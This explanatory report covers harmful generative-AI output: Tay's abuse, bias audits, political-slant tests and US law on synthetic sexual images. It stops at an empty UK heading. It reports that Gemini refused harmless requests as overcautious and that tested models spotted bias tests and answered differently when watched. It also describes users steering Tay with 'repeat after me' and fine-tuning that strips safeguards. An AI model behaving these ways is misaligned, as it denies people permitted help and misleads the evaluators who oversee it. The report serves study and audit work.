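# Biased, obscene or inflammatory AI-generated content: how to recognise it, stop it and regulate it

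## What the problem is and who can act on it

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video on request. Some of their output demeans a group of people, sexualises a real person without consent, or encourages violence. An early and well-documented case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew within a day.

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team built Tay as an experiment in casual conversation. According to the BBC's *Microsoft chatbot is taught to swear on Twitter*, the company aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds, trained it on large amounts of anonymised public data, and got help from improvisational comedians. People could write to it on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe. Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it, which meant strangers' messages could shape its later posts.

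Some users set out to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Tay obeyed the request "repeat after me", so a user could dictate a sentence and Tay would post it under its own name. It also gave offensive answers that no one had dictated. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) describes posts that supported Nazis, made sexual comments, and insulted women and Black people. NPR (2016) pointed out that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", but Tay apparently lacked that safeguard. It had canned answers for a few sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, so Microsoft had evidently foreseen some of the risk.

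Microsoft first deleted posts, then took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch. By then the bot had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or roughly 100 times a minute, too fast for anyone to read every tweet before it went out. The company blamed a "coordinated effort" by some users, but the computer scientist Kris Hammond said, "I can't believe they didn't see this coming" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online*, 2016). Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016).

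The shutdown mostly worked, but screenshots of the deleted posts kept circulating. On March 30, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test and had to take it down again.

### The parts of a generative system

Microsoft could act so fast because it both made and ran Tay. Today, one company often makes an AI system and another runs it, and each can change only some of its parts.

A developer, the organisation that trains the model, starts with training data, which consists of enormous collections of text or images, much of it from the internet. A training program gives the model a piece of this data with something missing, such as the next word of a sentence or the clean picture underneath added noise. It then compares the model's guess with the original and slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to make the next guess better. Everything the model can do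 depends on these weights, and if the data contained slurs and pornography, the model can usually produce those too.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. The operator, the company that offers the model to users, then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before any user writes to it. Operators can also add filters, separate programs that check requests or outputs and block those classified as harmful. The interface is what the user interacts with directly, such as an app or a chat window.

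| Part | Who can change it | What a change achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Keeps material out of the next model, but leaves the current one as it is |
| Weights | Developer, and anyone else who has a copy | Alters what the model is able to produce |
| Fine-tuning | Developer, anyone with a copy of the weights, and sometimes a customer through a paid service | Alters what the model tends to produce |
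| System prompt | Operator | Alters behaviour at once, though a cleverly worded request may get around it |
| Filters | Operator | Block some requests or outputs without any change to the model |
| Interface | Operator | Limits who can ask, for what, and how often |

One company may be both developer and operator. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and offers it to the public. If an insurance company gives its customers a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI is still the developer but the insurer is the operator. Often a third party, the platform, publishes the output. Tay's platform was Twitter, which could have suspended the account but had no access to the model.

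Unlike Tay, most current chatbots have weights that stay fixed while people use them, so an abusive conversation does not directly retrain the model for everyone else. Users can still influence the responses they get themselves, and that is enough to cause most of the harm in this field.

### Kinds of harmful output

Biased output demeans a group or serves it worse than others. The bias can be obvious in a single answer, as in the chatbot Tay's insults, or visible only across many answers. For example, an image generator may draw nearly every doctor as a white man without ever producing an offensive picture.

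Obscene or sexually abusive output includes illegal sexual material, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, sexual or nude images of a real person who did not agree to them) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The people in such images may never have used the system, since a user needs only a photograph of them to make the images.

Inflammatory output urges or is likely to provoke violence, hostility or discrimination against people. Its effect depends heavily on who publishes it and when, so a sentence that is harmless in a history lesson may be dangerous during a riot.

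### How the output comes about

The same offensive image can have different causes, and the cause determines what to fix and who is to blame. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, derived six "mechanisms" of harm from reports of real incidents. For harmful content, the most useful distinction is between a system that mistakenly produces it without being asked, a user who seeks it, and an operator who chose weak limits.

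If a teacher asks an image generator for pictures of scientists and gets only men, the cause probably lies in the training data or the fine-tuning. The developer has to correct it, and there is no reason to ban the teacher. Whether the developer is to blame depends on whether reasonable testing would have caught the problem. Hoffmann calls such cases AI failures and thinks they show either that existing tests are not good enough or that companies do not apply them properly.

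The problem is different when the user wants the harm. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan used a voice-synthesis model from the company ElevenLabs to make hateful and violent recordings in the voices of celebrities. The users carry most of the blame, since the model imitated voices as its developer intended. Making the model worse at imitation would mostly hurt legitimate users, so the more promising remedies are to ban abusers and control whose voices users may copy. Hoffmann doubts that technical measures alone can solve misuse, because a model lacks the context to recognise malicious intent. For example, a guardrail that prevents phishing emails will probably also block some ordinary emails.

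For some operators, the harmful output is the product. A "nudify" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Asking its operator to install a better filter is pointless, because the filter would block what the operator sells. Pressure has to come from outside, for instance from a legal ban, and the operator shares the blame with the user. Most operators with weak limits have other aims, which may include fewer refusals or an earlier launch, so Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm somewhere in the middle. The sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced in 2025 and 2026 also raise the question of how much an operator should have foreseen.

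In practice the causes overlap. Microsoft blamed users for what happened with Tay, and Hammond blamed Microsoft. I think both explanations apply, because users attacked a system that Microsoft had left poorly protected.

Nobody had dictated the Holocaust answer, so it looks at least partly like the system's own error. Outsiders often lack the information to determine what caused an incident. Hoffmann examined a random sample of 200 AI incidents and in 48 could not tell whether a user had misused an ordinary model or someone had designed the system to do harm.

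### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether anyone can stop a model's output depends above all on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on computers that its operator controls, and users can only send it requests. The operator can therefore ban a single user, shut the model down completely, or impose restrictions in between. Microsoft hosted Tay, so it could shut the system down without anyone's permission.

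An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that someone with the right technical background can write a program that runs the model without its safety filters. They can also fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose, which is harder because it takes suitable examples, computing power and some expertise.

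The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update on technical safeguards, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid protective measures. A likely reason is that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of them, as Jain and colleagues write in a passage quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). If safety training is such a wrapper, a little more training can remove it, and the old ability returns.

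Once a model's weights are public, neither the developer nor anyone else can also withdraw all the existing copies. If Microsoft had published Tay's weights, it could still have closed the Twitter account, but anyone with a copy could have opened another. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can likewise shut down only its own service.

Before releasing a model, developers can at least test whether an attacker could retrain it to produce harmful material. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them to follow its safety policies and then fine-tuned versions of the larger model as an attacker might, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Those tests covered biological, chemical and cyber dangers, so they reveal little about how easily someone could make the model produce racist or sexual material.

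Publishing weights still has benefits, because outside researchers can study the model, reproduce results and look for flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated people. This is only slightly reassuring for sexual images, because one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and offer it through a website that requires no skill to use.

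### Who causes the harm and who suffers it

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined how these harms arise in practice. They took 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public collections of news-based reports, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two of the researchers labelled each incident with up to two harms, up to two groups of victims, and every contributing failure that applied, so the categories overlap.

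Problems in how people used the system contributed to 301 incidents, about 60% of the total. Malicious use alone accounted for 198. Failures in development and testing contributed to 118, failures of design (mostly in the collection and use of data) to 112, and failures around release to 9. A safety guardrail failed in only 13 incidents, and adversarial prompts succeeded in 19. These counts may understate operators' responsibility, because the scheme has no category for an operator who chose weak limits and some of those cases may be counted as malicious use.

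Most incidents harmed people who had not been using the system. Among the harms most relevant to this report, the researchers counted 48 cases of toxic content, 46 of sexualisation and 12 of stereotyping. Incidents that combined malicious use with psychological harm usually involved pornographic material of someone who did not know about it. When Li and colleagues could identify the nudification tool, it ran on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. They suspect that most nudification sites use open models, but concede that there is rarely enough public information to tell.

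This separation between users and victims weakens an ordinary check on bad products, which is that dissatisfied customers can complain or leave. The woman in a fake nude was never a customer. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to protect people like her unless an outside body rewards or compels them.

Studies of AI in general have produced different results. AI failure was the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample of 200 incidents, accounting for 89 cases, and Velázquez and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 639 incident reports found that users suffered most of the harm. The most likely explanation is the mix of systems. Hoffmann's cases include driver-assistance software and facial recognition, which can do serious damage by making a mistake, while a generator of convincing images or voices is useful to someone who wants to hurt another person.

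All these numbers depend on what journalists notice and report. Deepfakes attract attention, but faults that companies find in their own testing usually stay private. Li and colleagues also assumed the worst case where a report left the outcome unclear. Their data show which failures and harms occur together, but not whether one caused the other. The count is probably least informative about bias. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and a model that slightly favours one group across millions of answers may never cause such an event, so the 12 cases of stereotyping are very weak evidence of how common it is.

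## Judging whether output is biased

Some bias shows only across many answers, so an evaluator has to collect many outputs and compare them with a standard. People disagree far more about which standard to use than about how to count the results.

### Two kinds of harm

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines representational harm as portraying or referring to someone in a negative, stereotyped or unfair way because of their identity. Allocational harm occurs when a system inequitably distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces the distinction to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues, and gives the example of image searches for "doctor" that returned more men than women. Those results may affect people's beliefs about who belongs in medicine, even though nobody loses a job because of them.

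Allocational harm is easier to measure than representational harm because an evaluator can count who gets the interview, while representational harm happens in the minds of the people who see the output. Corvi, Washington and colleagues therefore separate what a system does from its effect in the world in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025). Counting male doctors in the output measures only what the system does, so measuring the effect requires studies of people. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues cite such studies in *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) to argue that people who do not see themselves in a profession are less likely to imagine a career in it.

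### Three standards and how they conflict

One possible standard is that output should mirror the population. If 40% of doctors are women, about 40% of the generated doctors should be women. This is accurate, but van der Linden and colleagues warn that it can make existing inequities look natural. If employers kept women out of a profession for decades, a generator that mirrors the profession will continue to show few women.

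Another standard is that the answer should stay the same if only the person's group changes. This suits hiring and lending, but it does not help with a request for "a doctor", which mentions no group that an evaluator could swap. It can also give the wrong answer when a difference between groups matters. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the US military draft applies to men but not women, and that a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

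Wang and colleagues then wrote 16,000 questions, half requiring the model to distinguish between groups and half requiring it not to. Some of the usual methods for reducing bias made models worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The models may still have learned about the differences between groups. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Ten models gave better answers when asked to identify any relevant difference before deciding.

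A third standard is to show groups equally, whatever their share of the population. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) uses a 1:1 ratio of men to women. Three older models were far from that ratio for "doctor", showing 88% to 100% men. Equal shares can widen people's idea of who could do a job while misinforming them about who does it now.

The mirror standard and the equal-shares standard conflict whenever the population is uneven. If the population is 40% women, images of it should be 40% women under the first standard and 50% under the second. Hiring has a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 600 of the men and 500 of the women have the required experience. A system that shortlists every qualified applicant treats men and women alike, but it selects 600 men and 500 women. To shortlist equal numbers, it would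 have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women, so two applicants with identical CVs could get different results.

For decisions about individuals, treating similar inputs alike is the most defensible starting point, because any departure from it disadvantages a particular person. For images, the right standard depends on the use. A children's book about careers and an illustration for a labour market report can reasonably show different proportions of each group. Either way, the evaluator should choose the standard before looking at the output, since almost any result will meet one standard or another.

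### A worked test with images

In an invented example, an evaluator asks a generator for "a doctor" 200 times and gets 30 women, or 15%. The benchmark is 40%, the share of women among doctors in the country where the operator offers the service.

Another 200 images would probably give a slightly different number, so the evaluator needs a margin of error. For a share p among n independent images, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or about 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 10% to 20%. The 40% benchmark is far outside that interval, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. This generator, with this prompt and these settings, draws too few women to match the benchmark.

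A test with too few images can miss bias. If the evaluator had made only 20 images and 6 showed women, the interval would run from about 10% to 50%, and the generator would appear to pass under both the mirror and the equal-shares standard.

Suppose the developer then improves the model, and a new set of 200 images includes 74 women, or 37%. The interval is about 30% to 44%, which includes 40% but not 50%. Whether the developer has finished depends on which standard is right, and no statistical test can determine that.

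The benchmark also involves judgement. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared images with US labour statistics. Women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeepers, so they used a weighted average of 46% for "cleaner". The 48% figure for women among "scientists" combines physicists (about 20%) with psychologists (about 75%). Someone also has to decide who in a picture counts as a woman. Gupta and Brown used a face-analysis program, DeepFace, and one of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the program's classification on 48.

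### What audits of image generators have found

Gupta and Brown made 8,000 images with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. Each model produced 100 images for each of 20 occupations, using five prompt wordings. Men were shown in 76.4% of the images. Women's share averaged 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the model, and only 1% to 18% of the scientists were women.

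SD 3 Medium, the newest of the four models, improved on the oldest by the mirror standard, with the average shortfall against the workforce falling from 27 to 20 points. By the equal-shares standard the two models were almost the same, since the average distance from an even split was 28.9 points for the oldest and 29.1 for the newest.

These are older models, but newer ones have strong defaults too. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for a photorealistic person without mentioning a job, sex or ethnicity. With each model, he made 400 images for each of four wordings.

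| Wording | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Of all 3,200 images, 61.5% show women, which looks only mildly uneven but doesn't reflect either model's results. An evaluator who had tried only "someone" would have concluded that OpenAI's model favours women. The models were alike on race. DeepFace classified over 96% of the people as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black.

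*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports that six open models drew every nurse as a woman. Five of them drew 92% to 100% of surgeons as men, while the sixth, FLUX, drew more women than men. About 17% of surgeons in the UK are women, so a generator that matched the profession would still draw about 83% of surgeons as men.

Text models can err in the opposite direction. Van der Linden and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write over 1.5 million short profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. Women are 46% of US doctors, but three of the four models made most doctors women. The profiles also showed very little variety within occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same sex. Such a model could come close to 50% women overall by making all the engineers women and all the truck drivers men, so evaluators should look at each occupation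 separately.

### How Google's remedy for one bias produced another fault

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Users soon found that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and about three weeks after the launch Google stopped the app from generating any images of people (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

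A day later, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the cause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). By his account, Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because it knew that image generators tend to make certain mistakes and it had users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. Separately, the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

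In effect, Google pushed the model towards equal shares, and the model applied this even to German soldiers of the 1940s, where historical accuracy was the only sensible standard. The doctor test above would not have caught the mistake, and the tuning would probably have passed it. To find the fault, Google needed to test requests whose results the tuning should not have changed. Wang and colleagues, who open their paper with this episode, take a similar approach. Half of their questions cover cases where groups differ, and half cover cases where they do not.

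Overcorrection continued after 2024. In the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, Gemini 2.5 made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the US workforce, and 78% of engineers, compared with 15%. The same model made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, so a push for diversity can leave some stereotypes in place. Users who ask for diversity may get a similar reversal. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that such a request changed the chief executives drawn by Grok-2 Image from no women to only women. But the test used only ten images per prompt, so a result of zero is compatible with a true share of up to about 30%.

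### A worked test with CVs

The next example, also invented, concerns allocational harm. An evaluator gives a language model two copies of each of 1,000 CVs, identical except that one has a name common in group A and the other a name common in group B. The model recommends 620 (62%) of the A copies and 550 (55%) of the B copies for interview.

The gap is 7 points. Treating the two sets as separate samples gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45/1,000), or about 4 points, and an interval of about 3 to 11 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

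Because every CV appears under both names, the evaluator can measure the gap more precisely by comparing the two copies of each. Suppose the model recommended both copies of 520 CVs and neither copy of 350. Those 870 pairs show no preference. Of the other 130, the model recommended only the A copy in 100 cases and only the B copy in 30. If names made no difference, the split should be roughly even. The statistic for McNemar's test, which researchers often use for such pairs, is (|100 − 30| − 1)²/(100 + 30), or about 37, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The interval for the gap also narrows, to about 5 to 9 points.

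Since only the names differ between the copies, they must have caused the gap. This does not quite prove that race or sex did, because a name also hints at class, education and nationality. The gap also does not show whether the model rewards group A or penalises group B. One way to find out is to include copies without names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did this and found that some models scored named CVs above nameless ones, while others scored them below.

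The importance of a 7-point gap depends on its consequences. If 100,000 people from each group apply, about 7,000 fewer from group B get a recommendation, and each of them had a CV as good as one that the model accepted. A gap this large should therefore keep the system out of hiring until someone fixes it. A half-point gap could also be statistically significant in a large enough test, but in that case the harm from delay or a clumsy remedy might reasonably count for more.

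### What audits of hiring decisions have found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test much like this on 14 models, using real US job postings and 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than Black-sounding ones, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap economists found when they sent fictitious applications to large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

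A preference for Black applicants violates the standard of like treatment as much as a preference for White applicants does. OpenAI's models first favoured White names, then favoured Black names, and later showed no measurable gap. Gao and colleagues therefore suspect that developers' efforts to remove the original bias overshot before improving. This is plausible, but their study did not test the training itself.

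*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance. At the usual 5% level, about two of these would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and none of the differences remained significant. Candidates listed first gained at least as much from their position as any group gained from its names.

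Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what the requests were for. When the candidates differed only in name, the models called the request a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They then ranked the candidates equal in every case. An employer would learn little from such an obvious test about how the model behaves with real applicants. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of differing quality, the models volunteered this explanation only 2% of the time, so finding no gap there is better evidence of how they treat real applicants.

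Tests with simple prompts may still understate bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet not to discriminate, and the models hardly did so when the prompts were simple. When the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so reading their written reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models but used minimal prompts, so their result does not show that this weakness has gone.

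Whether a model appears biased can also depend on which question the evaluator asks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models 2,484 CVs in twelve versions each and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average, partly because the researchers had described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it played a senior expert.

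A company could therefore buy a model that recommends women slightly more often than men but offers them slightly less money. It should test the exact model, prompt and decision it will use, and repeat the test after each update.

### Dialect

Dialect, like a name, can convey who someone is. The best-known study of this is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, Nature, 2024), which covered 12 models up to GPT-4. Without mentioning race, the researchers showed each model texts in African American English or Standardized American English, for example "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up", and asked what the writer was like.

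Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associated the African American dialect with words such as "ignorant" and "lazy", much as white Americans had described Black people in surveys from the 1930s. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often. But when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved what the models wrote about race but had not removed the negative associations with the dialect.

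The effect persists in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, compared tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects and found negative stereotypes, which were stronger when a model was given both tweets together. Fine-tuning against the bias reduced it for some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but did not work consistently for pairs. Training may even help sustain the problem. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models, which score answers during training, often score mainstream English higher.

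It is less clear how strong the effect is in the newest commercial models. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names and caution that their findings may not apply to dialect. An operator whose system processes cover letters or chat messages should therefore test dialect separately, even if the system passes every test with names.

### Political slant

Political bias is harder to define than bias in hiring, because there is no equivalent of two identical CVs. An argument for higher taxes and an argument for lower taxes differ in content, and one may have better evidence. Defining it has nevertheless become commercially important, partly because the US government now has rules on neutrality in the AI it buys.

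In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five positions between strongly liberal and strongly conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
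- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than the earlier GPT-4o and o3, which scored 0.107 and 0.138. The models showed the most bias on emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal ones led to more biased answers than strongly conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, as the company acknowledges, so the rate among political responses is likely to be higher. If, say, one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

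Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used a method closer to the CV test. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, the first request might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic policy and the second for an essay in favour of its Republican counterpart. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

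The small differences at the top mean little, and even GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness but tested GPT-5 without a system prompt. It also used one of its own models as the grader, though it checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. High agreement between two models shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but they could still share a bias.

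Critics object to what such tests leave out. In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article reposted from Ars Technica, Edwards (2025) argues that OpenAI presents its work as a pursuit of objectivity but leaves a key term undefined and measures something other than objectivity. Most of the five faults OpenAI tests for concern manner, such as whether a model sounds opinionated or eggs the user on. A model could avoid them all and still get its facts wrong. Anthropic's pairs have a related weakness, since two equally polished essays count as even-handed even if the evidence favours one side. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. Its test also covers mainly US politics and only single answers, so it provides little evidence about long conversations or elections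 elsewhere.

One alternative is to ask users, as Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors did. Harrison (2025) reports that in their study, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted. Trust matters to a company that wants customers from both parties. But users can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, so their ratings cannot replace a check on accuracy.

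## Judging whether output is obscene or sexually abusive

A single sexual image can do serious harm, so a reviewer rarely needs the large samples required to detect bias. It is harder to know what to ask about the image, because a picture of a naked adult may be lawful, obscene or abusive depending on facts that are often outside the picture. People tend to use one label for all three. *AI and Online Safety*, a discussion paper from New Zealand's online safety organisation, Netsafe, lists non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) alongside pornography as "indecent and obscene content", which wrongly suggests that nudity is the problem in both cases.

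### Four categories

Lawful adult content shows invented adults, or real adults who agreed to be shown. An operator may still choose to ban it because of the kind of product it wants to offer.

Obscene content is sexual material so offensive that the law does not protect it. It does not have to involve a victim, and even a written story about fictional adults can be obscene.

The issue with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is consent, so even a tasteful fake nude could wrong the woman it shows. For this reason, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's ban on nudification tools both depend on a lack of consent.

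CSAM laws exist to protect children. A child cannot validly consent, so evidence that a 15-year-old agreed to a sexual picture changes nothing.

An image can belong to several categories at once, in which case the strictest rule should apply. If a pupil makes a fake nude of a 15-year-old classmate, a reviewer should treat it as CSAM without considering whether the classmate consented or whether a jury would find the image obscene.

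### The US obscenity test

The US Supreme Court set out its test for obscenity in Miller v. California (1973). As quoted in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), a federal appeals court's ruling on AI-generated images, the test has three parts, and material is obscene only if it meets all of them:

1. The average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex.
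2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

An explicit medical illustration has scientific value, so it is not obscene even if it offends someone. The obscenity test is hard to automate because standards differ between communities and a filter cannot assess a whole novel's literary value from one paragraph. An operator therefore needs a simpler rule, such as a ban on all explicit images.

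Stanley v. Georgia (1969) allows Americans to possess obscene material in their own homes, but it gives nobody the right to sell or send it to them. The ruling therefore doesn't protect a company that delivers an obscene image to a customer, though it might protect someone who makes the image on a laptop with an open-weight model, at least against a charge of possession.

### Synthetic images of children in US law

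In the full opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Judge Lee traces how US law came to treat real and invented children differently. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban the distribution of sexual images of real children even when the images were not obscene. It reasoned that producing the images involved abusing a child and that circulating them harmed that child further. In Osborne v. Ohio (1990), the Court also let states ban possession at home, because reducing demand could reduce abuse.

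Congress extended the federal ban in 1996 to computer-generated images that only appeared to show a child. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002) because no child had taken part in making such images. The government had argued that abusers could use the images to groom children and that the images encouraged abuse, but the Court found the link to actual abuse too remote. The government also said that the ban would shrink the market for real material. The Court found this implausible, because few producers would risk prison by abusing children if they could use synthetic images instead. The government also feared that prosecutors would be unable to prove which images were real. The Court answered that the government may not ban lawful speech merely because it resembles unlawful speech.

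The 2002 ruling did not cover altered photographs of real children. A separate provision bans those, and nobody in the case had challenged it. The Court remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children, so a "nudified" photograph of a pupil is in a different legal position from a picture of a child who does not exist.

Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which bans obscene images of minors even when the minor does not exist. Because the Constitution does not protect obscenity, this law was easier to defend than the 1996 law. But its focus on obscenity also made Stanley, the case about possessing obscene material at home, relevant to synthetic images of children.

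Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and made hundreds of sexual images of invented children. Meta reported an Instagram account that had sent such images to a minor, and police traced it to him. He faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of transferring them to a minor. A district court dismissed a fourth charge of possessing them, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on August 25, 2026. The judges reasoned that Stanley v. Georgia protects the possession of obscene material at home, and that the exception in Osborne v. Ohio did not apply because the government conceded it could not link the images to any real child.

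This ruling does not make it legal to produce or share such images, and the other three charges remain. In 2025, the Eighth Circuit rejected a similar challenge over anime images in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, but the charge there was for receiving the images, which *Stanley* does not protect.

The Seventh Circuit judges had misgivings about the result but said only the Supreme Court could change its own precedents. Two of the three asked the Court for guidance in a separate opinion. They recalled Justice Thomas's 2002 warning that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that an image showed a real child. In November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also urged the Court to clarify the law.

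Better evidence could also change the outcome. In 2002 the Supreme Court left room for the government to show a stronger link between synthetic images and abuse, but in Anderegg the government largely repeated its old arguments. The Seventh Circuit looked at some of the research itself and found it inconclusive. A model's training data could provide another argument, because if the model learned from photographs of abuse, it is less clear that its output involved no real child. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, offenders train models on large amounts of abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child.

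### How UK law differs

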